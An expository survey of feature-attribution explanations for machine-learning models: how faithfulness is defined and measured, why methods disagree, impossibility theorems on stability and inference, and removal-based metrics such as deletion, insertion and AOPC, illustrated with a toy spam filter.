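# Faithfulness of feature rankings: how it is measured, and whether choosing the more faithful method helps people understand a model

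## What a feature ranking claims, and why there is no answer key

A feature ranking lists the inputs, or features, of a machine-learning model in order of how much the model relied on them. Features may be words in a message, patches of an image, time points in a recording or columns in a table. People want these rankings because many of the most accurate models are black boxes. Nobody can tell how they produce their outputs by inspecting their parts, so people have to study their inputs and outputs instead.

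Most rankings are made by sorting feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to the output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a ranking as the order of features from largest weight to smallest. This order doesn't show the gaps between scores, so a feature that scores slightly higher than the next looks the same as one that scores much higher. If a method gives negative scores to features that push the output down, somebody also has to decide whether a strongly negative feature belongs near the top or at the bottom.

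A local ranking concerns a single prediction, such as the filter's decision to block this message. A global ranking covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes one way to get global scores from local ones, which is to combine the local scores from many inputs, with more weight on the common inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that a feature can matter globally but be irrelevant to a particular prediction, or the other way round.

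### How the common methods produce scores

An explanation method is any procedure that produces attributions or rankings for a model. Four kinds recur in the research.

Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the model's output falls. A larger fall gives that part a higher score. Zeiler and Fergus did this to image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by placing a grey square over different parts of a picture.

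LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many variants of an input by switching off random words or image patches, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and note how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A feature's attribution is its average change over every possible order of arrival. If N is the set of n features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, feature i receives

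$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so defining v(S) requires a convention for the features outside S. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the features in S.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, so they fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.

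### Faithfulness, and what people mistake for it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Other researchers call roughly the same thing fidelity or correctness. Usage is inconsistent, and Subhash and colleagues found that one property had been called robustness, stability and even fidelity.

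Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Better decisions by users are therefore no evidence of faithfulness. For similar reasons, they say faithfulness tests should not use human judgement of explanations or human-written answer keys, because a person who could tell whether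 an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model.

Whether an explanation is faithful is also separate from whether the model is accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. According to LIME, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation may well be faithful, but anyone grading explanations by how sensible they seem would have marked it down because it looks absurd.

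Stability across retraining is also easy to confuse with faithfulness. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compares feature rankings from many similarly accurate models of the same traffic scenes, using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.32 for one family of models and 0.07 for another, built on graph neural networks. Those rankings could all be correct, because models that perform equally well may rely on different features, and a faithful ranking has to change when the model does. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that faithfulness and stability conflict when features are correlated.

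Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to ask whether an explanation is simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so there will always be inputs where it departs from the model's reasoning, and a determined critic will find them. Researchers had been publishing such counterexamples against one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful in one neighbourhood of inputs but not in another. They leave how to measure this as an open problem. Someone choosing between two methods needs only relative faithfulness, which is the claim that one method is more faithful than the other, regardless of how faithful either is.

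### A spam filter with a known formula

Even relative faithfulness is hard to settle, as a toy example shows. Suppose a spam filter has three yes/no features: whether the word "free" appears, whether "winner" appears, and whether the sender is unknown. The score starts at 0.1, then rises by 0.6 if one or both words appear and by 0.2 if the sender is unknown. A message with all three features scores 0.9.

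We can remove the features one at a time and use the drop in score as each feature's attribution. Without "free", the score is still 0.9 because "winner" is there, and without "winner" it is also 0.9. With a known sender, it drops to 0.7. The attributions are 0, 0 and 0.2, so the sender ranks first.

If we now compute Shapley values, treating an absent feature as a "no", the two words tie for first place and the sender comes last. Whichever word is added first contributes 0.6, and the other contributes nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3. The sender always contributes 0.2, so it gets 0.2.

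LIME can rank the two words above or below the third feature, depending on how quickly a variant of the message loses weight as features are removed. Suppose the linear model is fitted to all eight possible variants. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.3 for each of the two words and 0.2 for the third feature. If each removed feature halves a variant's weight, all three coefficients are 0.2. As the weighting becomes very steep, they approach 0, 0 and 0.2. Gradient methods need a smooth function, so for those, let the two words count up to a cap, with the output flat beyond it.

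| Method | "free" | "winner" | Unknown sender | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | sender |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | the two words |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | the two words |
| LIME, weight halves per removal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | three-way tie |
| LIME, very steep weighting | near 0 | near 0 | 0.2 | sender |
| Gradient (capped version) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | sender |
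| Integrated gradients (capped version) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | the two words |

We know exactly how this filter works, and every number in the table is correct. Removal measures how far the score would fall if one feature were deleted and the rest stayed. Shapley values divide among the features the 0.8 difference between this message's score and an empty message's. Both rankings are defensible, but either could mislead a spammer trying to lower the score. Deleting "free" because Shapley values rank it at the top would leave the score unchanged, while removal gives both words zero even though deleting them together takes the score from 0.9 to 0.3.

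Researchers have not treated this situation consistently. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network with two inputs, either of which is enough to saturate the output. Removing one input changes nothing and the gradient is zero, which they count as a failure of both the removal and gradient approaches. In a similar case, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between two methods "somewhat subjective". Their function returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, against a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it evenly.

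Part of the trouble is the format. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps and similar displays rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. In the spam filter they don't, because what "free" adds depends on whether "winner" is present, and a single number per word can't express that. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. We could explain the spam filter by giving its formula, but that wouldn't work for a large neural network.

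### Why ground truth is missing

Ground truth in this field means an independently known answer to which features a model relies on. It is typically unavailable in the real applications where people use explanation methods, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and more computing power would not supply it.

One obstacle is that a model's inputs and outputs show what it computes but not how. Imagine two programs for the spam filter that give every possible message the same score. Program A checks for "free" first and stops if it finds it, while program B checks for "winner" first. On the example message, A never checks for "winner", so in one natural sense A relied on "free" and B did not, but no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell the two programs apart. Sundararajan and colleagues make this limit a requirement called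 implementation invariance, under which two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions. That is a reasonable rule for describing a function, but attributions that follow it cannot reflect differences in the reasoning process, which the definition of faithfulness mentions. Jacovi and Goldberg list the idea that equal predictions imply equal reasoning among the assumptions behind existing tests, and they leave the question of its merits to later work.

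Correlated features cause a different problem, because one carries information about another. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. The fitted model used only three of them (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement). One version of the Shapley value, which fills in missing features from patients who share the known values, still gave the seven unused features non-zero scores. Another version, which fills them in from a fixed baseline, scored those seven at exactly zero. A tiny amount of noise, enough that no two patients shared a value, also made all ten of the first version's scores identical. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such scores could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a forbidden attribute.

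If faithfulness concerns what the model relies on, those seven scores are errors. A biologist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the disease might not consider them errors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the two ways of filling in missing features as suited to different purposes, with neither right in general.

"Importance" has several meanings, which Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish in *Null importance* by defining when a feature is unimportant. A feature may be functionally irrelevant, meaning that changing it never changes the model's output. It may be statistically unrelated to the outcome, either on its own or once the other features are known. It may have no risk-based importance, meaning that leaving it out does not reduce predictive accuracy. Or it may have no causal importance, meaning that intervening on it does not affect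 the outcome. Suppose the word "free" is functionally relevant to a company's spam filter and associated with spam, but always appears together with "winner" in the company's mail. A new filter trained without "free" would do just as well, so the word's risk-based importance is zero. Its causal importance may also be zero, since deleting the word from a fraudulent message leaves the message fraudulent. Raskutti and colleagues think these meanings correspond to different scientific questions, and they object to benchmarking methods against one another unless the methods are known to target the same question.

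Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, arguing that every such method depends on choices about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare against and which nearby inputs count, so asking which of two explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed". The spam filter example partly supports this. But a ranking that put the colour of the sender's logo first would be wrong for any purpose that concerns the filter, because the logo isn't one of the filter's inputs. Faithfulness therefore rules out many rankings, even when it doesn't identify a single correct one.

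Researchers who build artificial ground truth must also choose what "importance" means. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it by how the output changes after an intervention on the input. That definition would rank the unknown sender first if applied to one feature at a time.

It is also hard to judge a method by its results on a real network, because when an attribution looks strange, the method may have failed or the model may have learned something strange. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of could not separate these two causes from each other or from the side effects of altering the data.

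### How far the methods disagree

Without an answer key, researchers can at least check whether the methods agree. Krishna and colleagues compared six: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad (a variant of the plain gradient). They applied these methods to models for two tables of personal data, news sentences, and photographs.

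They defined six measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two methods both place in their top k. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same direction of effect, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and the other is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. The rank correlation between the removal and Shapley rankings of the spam message is −1 when tied features share their average rank.

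The first dataset was COMPAS, which holds seven features on each of 4,937 criminal defendants, labelled by risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients times input, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the German Credit data, which has twenty features per loan applicant. It was also at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

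On news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that the same word rarely held the same position in both lists. This measure is strict because one extra word at the top of a list shifts every word below it, which can reduce agreement to zero even when the lists share nearly all their words. Rank correlations, which don't have this flaw, were higher but still modest, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

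Agreement between methods varied most on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Some of that gap must come from the size of the features, because the order of many thousands of pixels is much easier to disturb than the order of a few patches. LIME and KernelSHAP also both fit a linear model to the outputs for images with patches switched off, so they would probably agree whether or not they were right.

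Methods do not always disagree strongly. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) reports high agreement among most methods when models predict a number from a relational database, and agreement increased as the compared lists grew longer. Two procedures for estimating the same Shapley values often matched perfectly there. They diverged on a few tasks, which must be due to estimation error because both use the same definition of importance.

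This kind of disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. The two methods may be measuring different things, as in the spam filter example, or one may be failing to measure what it is meant to. Agreement is even weaker evidence of whether the methods are right, because methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistake.

### Two links

Whether a ranking helps a person understand a model depends on two things. The first is whether the ranking reflects what the model relied on. Researchers examine this with proofs, removal tests and planted behaviour. In a removal test, they delete or replace features in ranked order and record how the output changes. With planted behaviour, they train a model to follow a chosen rule so that they know the right explanation in advance.

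The other link is between the explanation and the reader, who may or may not understand the model more accurately after seeing it. A common test is forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's output. Either link can fail while the other looks sound. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights would improve people's decisions without reflecting the model at all. A ranking that puts the unknown sender first accurately reports how removing each feature alone changes the spam score, but a reader could easily conclude that "free" and "winner" are harmless.

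## What proofs rule out

Several theorems limit what even a carefully computed feature ranking can achieve. They depend on assumptions about the model, the data and the meaning of "faithful", and summaries often omit those assumptions.

### One ranking for many retrained models

Training usually involves chance. A model may start from random weights or learn from random subsets of the data, so training it again with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. Caraker and colleagues ask whether one ranking can serve all of these models. They start from a score φ<sub>j</sub>(f) for each feature j in model f, such as the average size of the feature's SHAP values over a dataset, and define three properties:

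- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φ<sub>j</sub>(f) > φ<sub>k</sub>(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The theorem assumes that for some pair of correlated features, j and k, one trained model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it does this for both models. But the second model gives k the higher score, so a faithful ranking would have to put k above j for that model, which is a contradiction.

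Taken literally, these definitions conflict even without completeness, because faithfulness to one model requires ranking j above k and faithfulness to the other requires the opposite order. The three-way choice makes sense if a faithful ranking may tie two features but never reverse a model's order. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker reading when they assess their own remedy.

The assumption is easy to satisfy. Suppose two features, j and k, are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. If a model scores j above k, swapping those two inputs gives an equally accurate model that scores k above j. If the training procedure has no built-in preference, each order occurs half the time. The assumption can be avoided with uncorrelated features, a procedure that always produces the same model, or one that favours a particular feature.

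Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make their ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models, which are sequences of small decision trees, on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. A dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans had three correlated pairs and no unstable ones.

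Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the breast cancer data. Among 20 small networks, 87% of feature pairs had flip rates above 10%, compared with 37% for the boosted models. Estimation error in SHAP explains little of this, since repeating the estimate 20 times on one unchanged network made only 11% of pairs unstable. *Signal or noise?* reports a similar problem in networks that classify electrocardiograms. All the networks performed well, but attribution maps from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.

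In the theorem, a ranking is "faithful" if it follows the chosen score φ, whether or not φ captures what the model relies on. If φ were the number of letters in a feature's name, for example, every model would produce the same order. The theorem's assumption would then fail, and sorting by name length would count as faithful and stable, even though the ranking would be useless.

### How lopsided the scores get, and how often they flip

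Gradient boosting tends to exaggerate the difference between correlated features. Each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones, so whichever feature the first tree uses absorbs most of the signal that the two share. If their correlation is ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance remains unexplained. Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and derive the ratio

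$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The ratios of split counts that they measured were much smaller at high correlations:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
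| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

A single split captures only part of a feature's signal, about 2/π of it for normally distributed data. Replacing ρ² with 0.6ρ² in the formula brings its predictions close to the results for one-split trees. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the impossibility proof doesn't depend on it. The ratio approaches 1 in large random forests, whose trees learn independently, and is infinite when lasso regression keeps one of two correlated features and drops the other.

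To measure how common instability is, they trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets and examined feature pairs with correlations above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

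A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, and large datasets have many pairs. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. If the less common order has a true frequency of 5%, it will appear in three or more of 20 models about 7.5% of the time. The datasets also came mostly from a benchmark collection, which may not resemble the data that companies use. On eight of them, the share counted as unstable varied from 50% to 75% depending on the training settings. Instability is evidently common, but the survey doesn't show that 68% of rankings are unreliable.

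### Averaging models and reporting ties

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's scores, and reporting a tie when the difference between two averages is within the noise. Averaging alone would not be enough, because if two features are exactly interchangeable, which one has the higher average is still random, however many models are trained.

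They illustrate the benefit with a simulation of 10,000 loan applications. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models the lender used. A lender could instead base the notice on the average and list two features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, as jointly responsible.

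Averaging over 25 models does not always bring the flip rate below 1%, although Caraker and colleagues say it does. In one of their own tests on artificial data, the rate fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. For two monthly bill amounts in Taiwanese credit card data, it was still 16%. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, it was 30%. They report that it fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so the averages they compared may all have come from the same models. Their formula for the number of models needed for a 5% flip rate, 2.71σ²/Δ², gives about 120. Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores, and σ is how much that difference varies between models.

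An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. The bank uses only one model, which may rely more on income than on the debt ratio, and a tie in the average would hide that difference. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

### What a score cannot reveal about changing a feature

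*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot, in general, be used to infer what would happen if a feature changed. People often make this inference. A rejected applicant, for example, might take a positive score for income to mean that earning more would help.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, where "complete" has nothing to do with ranking every pair. It means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

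$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they summarise the theorem as showing that no method can be both.

The proof also makes three assumptions about the setting. The feature must vary continuously around its current value. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image or an average over the training data normally does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models.

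Two models with a single feature show why an attribution isn't enough to infer how a small change in the feature will affect the output. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value be 1. Model A returns its input. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. But increasing the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model they have. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

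Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can have any local behaviour, whatever attribution a feature receives, so no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee better performance than random guessing across the whole class of models. For example, a test that always identifies models whose output rises must fail completely on some models whose output falls. Even when a feature's attribution is zero, the output may still be sensitive to that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

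This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. In one family of models, f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline distribution that has mean zero and mean square between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign about 30% of the time. The error rate depends heavily on how far the baseline is from x. If the baseline were the single value 0.9, the sign would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

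They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They checked whether attributions could predict either the direction of the change or whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. Every method performed close to guessing on the three image datasets, though the features were single pixels, which rarely matter individually.

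The simpler methods have an advantage here because both questions are about the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient is enough to answer the sensitivity question perfectly when the neighbourhood is small enough. SHAP and integrated gradients instead explain the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, which may be far away. Their poor results show that people shouldn't use them to predict the effects of small changes, though they may still explain the difference from the baseline correctly.

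### An irrelevant feature in first place

Shapley values can also conflict with a logical definition of relevance. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) study models whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if holding those features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

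One of their examples has four inputs, which we can picture as a maintenance switch and three sensors controlling a warning light. The light comes on when maintenance mode is off and exactly one sensor has tripped. At the moment, maintenance mode is off and no sensor has tripped, so the light is off. The three untripped sensors are enough to guarantee this, and no smaller set of inputs is enough, so maintenance mode is irrelevant to this prediction. Switching it on would change nothing, while tripping any one sensor would turn on the light.

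The Shapley value of maintenance mode is 0.17, and each sensor gets −0.12. Maintenance mode is irrelevant, yet it ranks first whether we sort by value or by absolute value. The calculation treats all 16 combinations of inputs as equally likely and measures how much the average output changes as we learn each feature's value. Before we know any values, the light is on in 3 of the 16 combinations. Learning that maintenance mode is off leaves 8 combinations, including all 3 with the light on, so the average doubles from 3/16 to 3/8. It also doubles if we already know the values of one or two sensors, but it doesn't change if we know all three.

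Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs. In 62% of them, at least one input pattern gave an irrelevant feature a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. The problem was less common per prediction, affecting about 10% of all pairs of a function and an input pattern. An irrelevant feature ranked first in about 0.16% of pairs.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature first. The problem is therefore not confined to tiny models. The proof doesn't establish how often it occurs in large ones, because their lower bounds on the number of misleading functions approach zero as a share of all functions as the number of inputs grows. Trained models are also not a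 random sample of all possible functions.

They conclude that Shapley values are an unsuitable foundation for explanations. The warning light example supports a narrower conclusion. As with the spam filter, the Shapley values answer one question correctly but are a bad guide to another. They measure how information about each input changes the expected output, not what keeps the light off.

### Ways around the proofs

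One response to these proofs is to restrict the kind of model. For a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients score each feature as its coefficient multiplied by its difference from the baseline, so dividing by that difference recovers the coefficient. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions that each only rise or only fall, the sign of a feature's score reliably shows the direction of its effect, provided the user knows which side of the baseline the feature is on. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still applies when the only restriction is a maximum slope.

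Removing the randomness from training is a weaker restriction. The boosting software that Caraker and colleagues used returns the same model every time from the same data if it doesn't sample rows or features at random, so the ranking never flips. But the ranking still depends partly on which rows happen to be in the dataset. When they trained 50 such models on different 80% samples of the same dataset, 45 feature pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when the randomness came from training.

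Users can also state exactly what they want to learn from a ranking. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and another records only the noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The second reading is not associated with the signal, but the model depends on it. Giving the second sensor a non-zero score is an error only if the user wants to know which measurements are associated with the outcome.

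Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions, including how missing features are filled in. Stating that choice makes a score interpretable, but the theorems still hold. Caraker and colleagues prove that their impossibility result also covers Shapley values computed by filling in missing features from cases that share the known values, if two correlated features have equal causal effects and symmetrical causal roles.

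When the question is precise, querying the model directly may be easier than using an attribution method. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues change the watermark's pixels at random many times and check whether the output moves by more than a set amount. This test never flags a model that ignores the watermark. If the model has a maximum slope, its output cannot jump up and down within a tiny range, so enough random changes will almost certainly reveal any sensitivity. For ten pixels, changes of up to 5% and a threshold of 1% in the output, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of sensitive models. For a single feature, a dozen queries would be enough. The queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the test suits a specific suspicion about a few features better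 than an open-ended search through hundreds.

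## Removing features and watching the output

If a model relies on the features at the top of a ranking, removing them should change its output a lot. Most published measures of faithfulness test this. Researchers rank the features, replace them with neutral values in ranked order, record the model's score after each step, and reduce the resulting curve to one number. Some measures instead start from a blank input and restore the features.

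In the formulas below, x is the input and f(x) is the model's score for the answer we are explaining. We write x<sup>−k</sup> for the input with its k top-ranked features replaced, and x<sup>+k</sup> for the input with all features except those k replaced.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion areas for image classifiers in *RISE*. For deletion, they turn a photograph's pixels black in order of importance, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability of the predicted class until the whole image is black. They plot this probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in ranked order, and a larger area is better.

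If we remove one of d features per step and join the points with straight lines, the areas are

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{-(k-1)})+f(x^{-k})}{2}, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{+(k-1)})+f(x^{+k})}{2}.$$

Both areas depend only on the order of the features. The sizes of the attributions make no difference.

The spam filter from earlier had two competing rankings. Shapley values put the words "free" and "winner" first, and removing one feature at a time put the unknown sender first. The filter's score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if either word appears and rises by 0.2 if the sender is unknown. Treating a removed feature as a "no" gives these curves:

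| Features removed or restored | Deletion, words first | Deletion, sender first | Insertion, words first | Insertion, sender first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.567 |

For the first deletion curve, the averages over the three steps are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.567. The words-first ranking scores better on both areas, although it is behind after one deletion and after two insertions.

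A third ranking puts "free" first, the sender second and "winner" last. Its insertion area is 0.7, the best possible for this message, and its deletion area is also 0.7, the worst possible. Once "free" is back, restoring "winner" adds nothing to the score, so the sender should come next. But during deletion, "winner" keeps the score high until it is removed in the last step. A method that does well on one area may therefore do badly on the other.

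Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed RISE, an explanation method that shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. On the ResNet50 classifier, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. RISE also beat LIME on both areas for VGG16, an older classifier. The test favoured RISE, because both RISE and the deletion measure work by blacking out pixels.

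These numbers can't be compared across models. All four methods in that experiment had smaller deletion areas on VGG16 than on ResNet50, but they also had smaller insertion areas, probably because VGG16 loses confidence faster when pixels are missing, regardless of which ones.

### Area over the perturbation curve

An earlier measure comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in the score over the first L removals, including the starting point:

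$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x)-f(x^{-k})\bigr].$$

They average this over all the test images, and a larger value is better. AOPC also uses only the order of the features. If we remove every feature, with the same steps and replacement values for each ranking, the ranking with the larger AOPC always has the smaller deletion area, because the scores start and end at the same values for every ranking. For the spam message, AOPC is 0.35 for words first and 0.30 for sender first.

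Samek and colleagues stopped much earlier than that. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the first 100, which covered 15.7% of the image, with random colours. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They stopped after 100 squares because they cared about the order of the most relevant regions, not the order of the background.

They also tested a random ordering as a baseline, because removing any part of an image may lower the output score. A gradient-based method did worse than random on one of their three image collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels, did best on all three.

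### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of a selected set of words:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x)-f(x^{-k}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x)-f(x^{+k}).$$

Comprehensiveness is the model's loss of confidence when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the loss when only the selected words remain, so lower is better, despite its name. DeYoung and colleagues apply these measures to a ranking by selecting the top k words. They either set k to the average number of words that people marked as evidence in the same dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The results depend only on the order of the words, and for a single k, only on which words are in the top k.

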